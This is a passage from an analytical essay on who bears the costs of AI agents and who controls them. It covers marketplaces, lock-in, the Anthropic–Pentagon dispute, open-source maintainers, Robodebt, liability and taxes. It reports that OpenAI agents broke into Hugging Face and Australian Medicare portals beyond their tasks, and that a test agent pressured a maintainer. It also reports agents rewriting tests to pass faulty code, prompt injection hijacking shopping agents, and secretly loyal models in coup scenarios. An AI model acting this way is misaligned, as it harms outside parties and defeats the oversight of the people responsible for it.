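If the service costs £102 per customer, the firm was only breaking even. It lost money on attentive customers and made up the difference from inattentive ones. No rival could keep offering £90 either, since its own inattentive customers would also be getting agents. The lower price would then rise however many firms competed, and attentive customers would lose a discount that inattentive customers had been paying for.

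The Business Times suggests that some firms will block agents, as Amazon has, while others may charge an agent more than a person looking at the same page or deliver its orders more slowly. The column predicts that the savings may be temporary. Whether they are depends on how quickly firms adapt.

### What deploying firms gain

A firm that deploys agents gains control over how its work gets done. The purchasing manager at the mixer firm used to need the cooperation of two buyers to change how the firm chose suppliers, and they might argue or quietly carry on as before. Now she can change it for every order by rewriting a paragraph of the agent's instructions. But the provider's limits still apply, and with the buyers gone, nobody at the firm is likely to tell her that a new instruction is a mistake.

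Large firms may gain more than small ones. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a company uses its own data to improve its agents, attracts more customers with them, and gathers more data. They also say the opposite could happen, because cheap agents could let a start-up do work that once needed a large staff.

Some firms could also gain influence over their customers' agents. Bansal and colleagues tested this by adding false awards, invented reviews and warnings about competitors to some businesses' descriptions. In others they hid commands disguised as system instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. A customer whose agent is easily manipulated could therefore lose control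 of a purchase to a seller and never find out.

### Why a personal agent may be hard to leave

A user who dislikes her agent's choices can switch to another agent, and this limits what providers can do. Von Thun argued in November 2026 that this limit will weaken. Chatbots are fairly easy to swap because the models behind them have become similar. An agent that has learned someone's preferences and connects to her bank, calendar and email is harder to replace, because she would have to teach a new agent her preferences and reconnect her accounts.

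Companies that own popular platforms can also use them to promote their own agents. Google can offer Gemini to people who use its search engine or an Android phone, Meta can offer Muse in WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft can offer Copilot in Office. These companies can also restrict rivals' access to their platforms, or buy the rivals. Von Thun expects the company behind a dominant agent to charge sellers high commissions, impose unfair terms and steer buyers towards whatever earns it the most money.

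He concedes that the market for agents is still competitive, and his argument rests mostly on what happened with search engines and social media. Lock-in is not certain, because a new agent that could read a user's old messages might learn her preferences in an afternoon, which would make switching easier than it is for most services today. But the company that holds the messages may not let a rival's agent read them. Amazon's fights with Perplexity and Meta show that a large platform may work to keep other companies' agents out.

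Market share shows how many people use an agent, but not how far its provider can change what they do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this. They consider every change that a firm could make to its system, work out how much each one would alter users' behaviour on average, and take the largest result. In symbols, performative power is

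P = max over f of (1/n) Σ d(zᵤ, zᵤ(f))

where n is the number of users, zᵤ is what user u does now, zᵤ(f) is what she would do if the firm made change f, and d measures how different the two are.

Suppose a provider's purchasing agent serves 1,000 firms. Let d be 1 if a change to the agent would make a firm buy its boxes from a different maker, and 0 otherwise. Giving more weight to price would move 120 firms to another maker. Putting one maker at the top of every shortlist would move 300. If these are the only two changes the provider could make, its performative power is 300/1,000, or 0.3, even if it never makes either. If half of those 300 firms started comparing suppliers for themselves and ignored the shortlist's ranking, the figure would fall to 0.15.

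Hardt and colleagues showed that a firm with little performative power can do no better than predict people's behavior from existing data, while a firm with a lot of it can profit by steering that behavior. Competition and outside options reduce this power, so the lock-in that worries von Thun would also make it easier for firms to steer people.

The preference for first offers suggests how large this power could be. In the least extreme case Bansal and colleagues found, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. If order alone explains the difference, a marketplace could raise the third business's share by about 47 percentage points by holding back the first two proposals until the third had arrived. At least that share of customers would then buy from a different business, without any change in price or quality.

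### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Providers also set rules through contracts and training. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court over such rules. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the history, which is mostly undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always forbade the military to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

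These terms gave Anthropic limited control, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI can combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a picture of anyone's whole life. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026) made the government's case more fully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that the military can't plan with confidence if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

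Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or to use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

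Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Lin, in California, ruled that the department could choose any supplier, but that these much wider measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this second law doesn't require hostile intent. The judges in the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't access the model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they also gave weight to the possibility that Anthropic could send updates.

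The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Lin had drawn a different conclusion from what appears to be the same incident. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge thought the second law required malicious intent as well.

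On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the department may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures.

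A provider's contract is a weak limit on a customer as large as the Pentagon, which can buy from a company with fewer conditions. The government can also make a refusal expensive for the supplier, although courts may limit how far it goes. The two restrictions would hold across the military only if every capable provider insisted on them. Training could be a stronger limit, because it affects what a model does whatever the contract permits.

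Neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could make rules on both. Without such rules, a company and a government department were negotiating the limits of state power in a supply contract.

### When leaders need fewer people to obey them

Government leaders have usually needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

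Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection and let a small group seize power without much human help. They describe three ways this might happen. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty before governments and armies deploy it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons. Executives at an AI company could attempt the second or third as easily as a head of state could.

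When a plan needs fewer participants, fewer people can expose it or refuse to go on. Suppose an unlawful plan, such as a coup, needs 300 officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of warning the public. The chance that at least one gives a warning is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If ten people can carry out the same plan with agents, the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another and a single warning may not stop a coup.

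People plotting to seize power might not be able to rely on their agents. OpenAI's agents went far outside their authorised test when they broke into Hugging Face, and a group that relied on thousands of such agents for its future would be taking a large risk. This protection would weaken as developers got better at making agents do what they are told. That progress makes a takeover by AI systems less likely, but it could also make the systems more useful to the plotters.

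Providers could instead train models to refuse unlawful orders. Agents might then protect the public better than soldiers do, since they have no families or careers to threaten. But a trick that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them, whereas a plotter has to persuade or frighten officials one at a time. Someone also has to decide which orders are lawful, and a clause that permits "all lawful uses" gives little protection if the people giving the orders make that decision.

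Replacing enough soldiers and officials would also take years. Armies still need people to repair vehicles, guard bases and carry ammunition, and legislators and officers would have time to object. They might not object, because each step could look small and have a good reason, as at the benefits office.

Agents could act as an equaliser here too. Journalists could use them to search government records for signs of a plot, and citizens could use them to organise against one. Rival companies and other branches of government would also have agents. These would help less the further they lagged behind the plotters' agents, and least against a group that had kept the strongest systems for itself.

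## Who bears the costs?

Many of the people burdened by an agent's work have no control over it. If a programmer has an agent write a small change to a free software project and submits it, the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, must review the change before they accept it.

Sending the change takes the programmer 2 minutes, and the project accepts 5% of changes like it. An accepted change is worth 100 minutes of her time, perhaps because it looks good on her CV, and another 200 minutes to the project. Each review takes 30 minutes. On average she gains 5 minutes' worth of benefit for 2 minutes' work, so she sensibly sends it. But everyone together gains 15 minutes' worth (5% of 300) for 32 minutes' work, a net loss of 17 minutes. The loss arises because the review is an external cost.

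When such a change took 60 minutes to write, people sent one only if it had more than a 60% chance of being accepted. With the agent, a 2% chance is enough, so people send more useful changes as well as more poor ones.

| Chance of acceptance | Sender's average gain (minutes) | Project's average gain | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | −20 | −17 |
| 12% | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 30% | 28 | 30 | 58 |

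A project that banned agents' work would avoid the changes with a 5% chance but also lose those with a 30% chance. At 12%, everyone together gains but the project still loses, and the sender has no easy way to compensate the reviewers out of her 10 minutes. Reviewers also can't tell how good a change is until they have spent some of the 30 minutes reading it.

### The people who review software

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares reviewers' time to a shared pasture. In an example by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, each herder gains from adding another animal, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. "AI slop", a term borrowed from developers, here means output that looks competent, takes little effort to make and is easy to mass-produce.

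The researchers analyzed 1,154 posts from 15 online discussions among software developers. In one, a developer described a team of six reviewers who together received 30 proposed changes a day. At the example's rate of 30 minutes per review, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on them. The researchers picked discussions in which developers had used the phrase "AI slop", so the posts show what developers complain about but not how common those complaints are.

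An agent's faulty work can also burden people other than the reviewer. For example, an agent may rewrite a test so that it accepts faulty behaviour. If a hurried reviewer misses this, a maintainer may have to track down the fault months later, or a beginner may copy it from a tutorial.

Curl is a free program for moving data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates that its software has about thirty billion installations. In 2019 curl began paying people who found security flaws, but Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January. Baltes and colleagues say that reviewers had been spending too much time on plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports.

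Ending the payments lowered the reward for sending reports, and at first this seemed to help. In his weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent, though it was too early to be sure why. By spring the invented flaws had almost disappeared, according to his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). But the total number of reports kept growing. Stenberg wrote that on one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months.

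Most of the new reports were accurate, which made them harder to deal with, because maintainers have to fix a real flaw and can't dismiss it as they would an invented one. Willison quotes Stenberg as saying the pressure was mainly mental, since the team could ignore the reports but felt responsible for curl's users.

In July the maintainers accepted no reports. Stenberg wrote afterwards that the team had recovered and gone back to work it enjoyed, and that several other projects had taken a break too. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the month, but no company signed up to become one. He took this to mean that companies using curl weren't worried, though they may also have been used to getting the maintainers' work for free.

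Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public. Stenberg expects this to spread the work among more people without reducing it. He also accepts that attackers will learn about some flaws before there is a fix, so part of the burden moves from the maintainers to curl's users.

On 5 November the curl project received 45 reports in a single email from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for free software. One of curl's maintainers had signed up for the service. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team classed five reports as minor security flaws, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. The reports were far too long, and the maintainers still had to write most of the fixes. Eleven bugs remained open when he wrote the post, and he said the project might reconsider taking part.

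The scanner has also greatly benefited curl's users. In September, an Anthropic researcher used it to find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time, which the team fixed in a release on 14 October. Nearly everyone who uses the internet benefits from a repair like that.

Senders can do more of the work themselves. Aisle, a company that uses AI to search for flaws, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, and its employees have written dozens of changes to the code. Stenberg describes the cooperation as entirely positive. Aisle's staff spent more time on each flaw than someone who only forwards an agent's report would, and the maintainers presumably spent less.

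Baltes and colleagues want projects to require evidence with every contribution, such as a test that reproduces the fault. Suppose that, in the example, this test takes the sender 8 extra minutes and saves the reviewer 10. A change with a 5% chance of acceptance is then no longer worth the sender's time, while one with a 12% chance still gains the sender 2 minutes. The project now gains 4 minutes from the latter instead of losing 6.

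This works only while the test takes the sender effort to write. According to Stenberg, making a good demonstration of a flaw used to be hard and now takes a prompt or two. Baltes and colleagues warn that a generated test may contain the same mistakes as the code it checks. They suggest also running the test on the old code, where it should fail.

They disagree with Stenberg about whether long but accurate reports are slop. He says no because the flaws are real, and they say yes because the extra text, which the maintainer has to read either way, makes reviewing harder without helping anyone judge the flaw.

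Some of the relief may have to come from outside the projects. Different people have run the same tools on the Linux operating system and reported the same bugs to its security list. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said this made the list "almost entirely unmanageable". In June 2026, GitHub, where many projects keep their code, began letting maintainers limit how many proposals an outsider can have open at once. Such a limit helps more when a few people send many proposals than when several hundred people each send a single report.

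### People and offices outside the task

Maintainers at least invite contributions, but Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had no part in the task that brought an OpenAI agent to its website in June 2026.

An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After another public body's site blocked its access to some data, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and copied non-public material. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

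| Date in Australia, 2026 | Who knew | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody had noticed | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 92 |
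| 24 September | The public | 97 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI then sent its email to an address for public tip-offs, which the agency's staff checked once a day. The agency also took days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

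The harm to patients seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent saw patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government believes the agent saw no personal data, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor and unacceptable.

Australian taxpayers paid for the response. Security staff, some working overnight, checked OpenAI's report and repaired the portal, and the government set up a task force and a rapid review. OpenAI apologised and promised its own Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The company is not expected to face any penalty. HeadTopics says that the agent broke no current law. The police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has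 considered whether the agent broke the law.

Services Australia learned about the breach only because OpenAI found it in a review of billions of test and training runs and reported it. Hugging Face had noticed the July attack itself. An office that doesn't detect a break-in depends on the company responsible to report it, and a less careful company might never look for one.

The Medicare breach was one of at least four in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian government sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests and had told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Anthropic said it had checked hundreds of millions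 of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Both companies' statements rest on their own checks.

AI agents can affect individuals too. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent pressured a real software maintainer. A maintainer in that position has to judge the software and also work out who is behind the messages and whether it is safe to refuse.

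### Young workers

A firm can also pass the cost of using agents on to workers by hiring fewer people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found from American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement of workers, but young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was now 19% below that of their peers.

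The 19% figure is a gap between groups, not the share of young staff that firms dismissed. Suppose two groups of jobs each employed 100 young people, and the less exposed group has grown to 110. A 19% gap would mean the more exposed group now employs about 89. Firms could reach that number without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave.

Counts of job cuts leave out applicants who were never hired. This could help explain how young workers fell behind even though only 2% of American firms reported AI-related cuts last winter. It also makes the harm easy for an employer to overlook, since the people affected never worked there.

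It is less clear that AI caused the gap. American technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which controls for events that affect the whole firm but not for those that affect its programmers more than its receptionists.

Remote work is another possible cause of lower employment among young people. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, and beginners may learn less when they work apart from experienced colleagues, so employers might prefer to hire people who already know the job. Because this would affect much the same occupations as AI, researchers have to separate the two effects before they can tell how much either matters.

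Evidence from Denmark suggests no large effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records for workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average changes of more than about 1%. But their data ended in 2024, before most firms had agents. An average across employed people can also hide a fall in the hiring of beginners, so the Danish and American results could both be right.

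If firms do hire fewer beginners, they will eventually bear some of the cost themselves. Baltes and colleagues point out that today's junior developers are the future supply of experienced reviewers. A firm that pays to train a beginner may later lose her to a competitor, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. If they all did, they would run short of experienced reviewers at about the time they needed more people to check agents' work.

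Software may now direct workers who keep their jobs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research on systems that assign and time tasks in ride-hailing and warehouses. Studies have linked these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. Most of that research predates agents that can plan work over several steps. The paper also mentions a 2025 prediction by Davidson and Hadshar that AI will direct more human labour.

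### Taking the blame

The mixer firm's purchasing manager still approves 200 orders a month but has time to check only ten properly. Suppose the agent orders £4,800 of boxes from a supplier that does not exist. She approved the order and could have refused it. But checking all 200 orders, at half an hour each, would have taken 100 hours a month, and the firm never gave her that time.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

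One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on their control panel had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

In a more recent and less clear-cut case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber's poor safety culture. She was at fault, but Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, watching for hours over a car that almost always drove itself.

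Blaming the operator can also let the problem continue. If the mixer firm disciplines its manager over the missing £4,800, it doesn't need to pay for more checking and the provider doesn't need to improve the agent, so the next manager will face the same 200 orders.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest finding out how many agents one expert can supervise without getting too tired or making too many errors. Organisations have long asked this about managers and their staff. The answer depends on the task, since a payment to a fraudster is harder to undo than a wrong draft. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter controls on irreversible actions.

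Responsibility is harder to assign when agents pass work to other agents. A request may look harmless to each agent in the chain, so they all carry it out, even though a person who saw the whole chain would have objected. The human who signed off at one end of the chain may then be the only person anyone can identify, which makes her easy to blame even if she never saw the step that went wrong.

Never blaming operators would also be unfair. Some are careless, and people who can't be held responsible have less reason to pay attention. A fairer test is whether the operator had the time, information and authority to prevent the mistake. By that standard, the purchasing manager could answer for the ten orders she examined, and the firm should answer for the other 190.

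### Robodebt

Agents make it easy for citizens to send requests to public offices. Offices can also use automation to make demands of citizens with little effort. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did this with a simple calculation and no AI agents.

The scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took each person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. The calculation spread her earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was on benefits.

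Staff used to look into such mismatches before the government demanded money. Robodebt instead made claimants prove that they owed nothing, often with payslips that were years old or came from employers that no longer existed. Those who couldn't find the evidence often paid. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The letters resemble the software changes, because each letter cost the government very little but could take the recipient days to answer.

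The Australian government wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. Some borrowed to pay or went without essentials. A royal commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Redress took about a decade. The government stopped relying on the averaging method in November 2019, shortly before a federal court declared one woman's debt invalid. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. If someone had paid A$2,000 in 2016 and received a refund in 2020, the government had held their money for four years. A judge approved a settlement of the victims' class action in 2021. The royal commission reported in 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475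 million in compensation.

A modern agent would probably notice that a person who works for half the year doesn't earn the same every fortnight. But better software would not have fixed the rest of the scheme. Officials had legal advice that averaging income was unlawful unless the law changed, and claimants had no quick way to get a person to look at their case. An agent that wrote more convincing letters could have led more people to pay debts they didn't owe.

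### Electricity, and the costs together

Running agents takes electricity, and people who live near data centres may pay for some of it even if they don't use agents. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of Ohio, where a power company told households to expect a $27 rise in their bills in June 2025, partly because of data centres. Utilities may also build for demand that never appears and then recover the cost from other customers. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, so one that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 pays for 85, and other customers could still end up paying for the remaining 15. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a review of existing research, concludes that the environmental harm worldwide falls mostly on marginalised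 communities, while a few wealthy companies and countries collect most of the benefits. These findings concern AI or data centres in general, so the share due to agents is unknown.

The table lists these costs alongside those borne by public services and websites. Some groups both bear costs and benefit. Software maintainers, for example, lose time to agents' reports, but the reports also make their software safer.

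| Who pays | What they pay | Who mainly gains | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | Time and strain | People who send contributions, and users of safer software | Detailed for curl, from its own maintainers. Elsewhere mostly developers' posts |
| Public offices, and people in their queues | Staff time and waiting | Claimants, many of them with good cases | Good that demand rose, weaker on AI's share of the rise |
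| Website owners | Server costs and lost advertising | Agents' users and providers | Weak, and often from companies with a stake in the answer |
| Organisations that agents break into | Investigation and repairs | The company testing or training the agent | Strong for Medicare and Hugging Face, weak on how often it happens |
| Young workers | Fewer first jobs | Employers, at least for a while | Good that a gap exists, disputed on whether AI caused it |
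| Operators | Blame for decisions they barely controlled | Deployers and providers | Case studies, mostly of older technology |
| People facing automated decisions | False debts and years of waiting | The government, until it had to repay | Strong for Robodebt, which did not use agents |
| Households near data centres | Higher bills and pressure on water supplies | AI companies and their customers | Moderate for some places, none on agents' share |

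## Which rules would shift the costs or spread control?

Some rules make the people who decide on an agent's work pay more of its cost, and others give people more say over the agent, but few do both. Suppose the mixer firm had to pay box makers £16.67 for the forty minutes spent on each quote. The nine extra quotes would cost it £150 and save it £120, so it would stop asking for them. The clerks would get their time back, but the firm would depend on its provider as much as before. A right to move the agent's records to another provider would reduce that dependence but would not save the clerks any time.

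| Rule | Who pays first | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | The deployer or provider at fault | People with losses worth suing over, and insurers |
| Taxes on AI | Providers, data centres or business customers | Governments, which decide how to spend the money |
| Opening platforms to rival agents | Large platforms | Users and rival agent companies |
| A duty to serve the user | Providers that earn money from sellers | Users |
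| Identification and audits | Developers and deployers | Platforms, auditors and regulators |
| Human decisions on firing | Employers | Workers, if the reviewer has time to think |
| Shared ownership | Existing shareholders | Whoever votes with the shares |

### Who pays when an agent harms a stranger

An agent can't own money or appear in court, so a stranger it harms has to claim from a person or a company. Suppose the mixer firm's agent gets into a box maker's computer while looking for prices and corrupts its order records, which cost £8,000 to restore. The box maker could sue the firm for giving the agent too much freedom, or the provider for building a model that breaks into computers. The purchasing manager is a less likely target, because employers usually answer for their staff's mistakes at work. Someone who uses an agent privately has no employer to pay the claim.

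The firm's contract with the provider may settle which of them pays in the end, but it can't take away the box maker's claim, since the box maker never signed it. The box maker still has to show what went wrong, though, and the firm and the provider hold most of the records.

In the United States, liability for harm caused by AI is mostly a matter of state law, which applies older rules on negligence and defective products. Since January 2026, anyone in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that the system acted on its own. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

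The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show a defect, damage and a link between the two, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim. They can do so for injury, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The box maker is a company, so it would have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

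Britain's equivalent is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament wrote with physical goods in mind. It is unclear whether software alone counts as a product under the Act, and the Law Commission has been reviewing the rules. Britain has a simpler arrangement for self-driving cars, in which the car's insurer pays the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for agents would give the box maker one obvious party to claim from, but it would require compulsory insurance and a way to identify whose agent did the damage.

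Insurance for harm caused by AI agents is currently patchy. General business policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so an outsider's lost money or working hours usually fall under professional or cyber policies, if the firm has them. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Specialists such as Armilla sell separate cover for AI failures. Insurers may become useful regulators, because they can charge less to cover an agent that has no permission to delete files.

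Liability works badly for harms that are small and spread over many people. Each box maker loses £16.67 on an unsuccessful quote, so if starting a claim costs £35, none will sue. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that the threat of a lawsuit does little to make people careful if victims are unlikely to sue or the person responsible couldn't pay. If only one victim in ten recovers a loss, the deployer pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes.

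Combining claims helps only if the victims suffered the same wrong. Robodebt's victims could sue as a group because one unlawful formula had produced all their debts, and the government had a record of each debt. The box makers couldn't show that the firm had wronged them, because it had asked for quotes that they offered for free.

### Taxes and the trouble of measuring harm

A tax can cover costs that no one would sue over. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to compensate people who bear the costs, and to fund oversight. They don't recommend a particular tax, and each option would apply to a different activity.

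Providers usually charge for a model's work by the token, a small piece of text. A tax on tokens would make agents more expensive to use, but it would miss most model training, and a firm could avoid it by running its own model. A tax on rented computing power would cover training too, but companies that own their data centres would escape it unless the law counted their own use. A tax on data centres' electricity and water would cover both training and use, whoever owns the data centre. Meters already measure both resources, and Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

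None of these quantities is a good measure of the harm an agent does. In the earlier example, a software project loses 20 minutes on average from a change with a 5% chance of acceptance, and gains 30 minutes from one with a 30% chance. The agent might use £1 of tokens to write either change. A 10% tax adds 10p, which is equivalent to 14 seconds of a programmer's time at £25 an hour. She gains 3 minutes from sending the worse change, so she would still send it. A 125% tax would stop her, but would also more than double the price for people whose agents burden nobody.

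A refundable deposit would match the harm more closely. Suppose the project takes £3 (about 7 minutes of her time) and keeps the money if it rejects the change. She would then lose almost 7 minutes on average by sending a change with a 5% chance of acceptance, so she wouldn't send it. Sending one with a 12% chance would still leave her nearly 4 minutes better off, and the lost deposits would just cover the project's average loss of 6 minutes. The drawback is that £3 means much more to a student in a poor country than to a company.

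An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but not on an AI agent that replaces the worker, so the tax system slightly favours the agent. Faivre and Cen consider taxing AI services or unusually high AI profits to make up the lost revenue. But a tax on AI services would also fall on firms that use AI to help their staff, and firms would relabel their software to avoid it. Faivre and Cen also suggest taxing companies that market themselves as selling AI, which would at least discourage them from exaggerating the role of AI in their products.

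There is little evidence on how any of this would work. Faivre and Cen cite a study of South Korea's so-called robot tax, which was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. The change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. They worry that companies might respond to a tax on AI by moving their computing abroad, passing the tax on to poorer users, or lobbying for exemptions. They also think some harms, such as discrimination, shouldn't have a price, because a company could then treat them as an ordinary business expense.

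Using the tax to fund oversight avoids the worst of the measurement problem, because the tax only has to cover a budget, not match anyone's loss. Oversight budgets are small so far. For 2026, Congress gave the federal standards agency at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for its centre for AI standards. The clerks and maintainers would still get nothing unless the law set aside some of the tax revenue for them.

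### Opening platforms and making agents loyal

Competition rules deal more directly with control. Sally Hubbard argues for them in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (June 2026), a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. She calls for rules to stop dominant companies from using their infrastructure to shut out rivals, along with audits and limits on surveillance. She also wants agents that do the work of a lawyer or an estate agent to owe their users the same duties as a human would. A later report from the institute, which von Thun co-wrote, proposes using competition law to stop large companies from favouring their own agents, and interoperability rules so that users can easily switch.

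Europe has gone furthest with interoperability, letting rival agents use the same functions as the platform's own agents. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) explains the European Commission's decision of 16 July, which requires Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services. Six, including the microphone, camera and screen, must be open to any app. For the other five, such as operating apps through simulated taps, Google may require a certificate from either Google or an approved independent body. Google's own services must meet the same conditions.

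Google has appealed, and its draft terms are due in February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether people will switch. The main objection is security. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) argued before the decision that forcing Android open in this way would make it less secure. Bologa wants regulators to test such claims, because a company with a commercial motive can still be right about the danger. A user may understand why an assistant would listen to a conversation but have no way to judge whether it keeps the recording safe.

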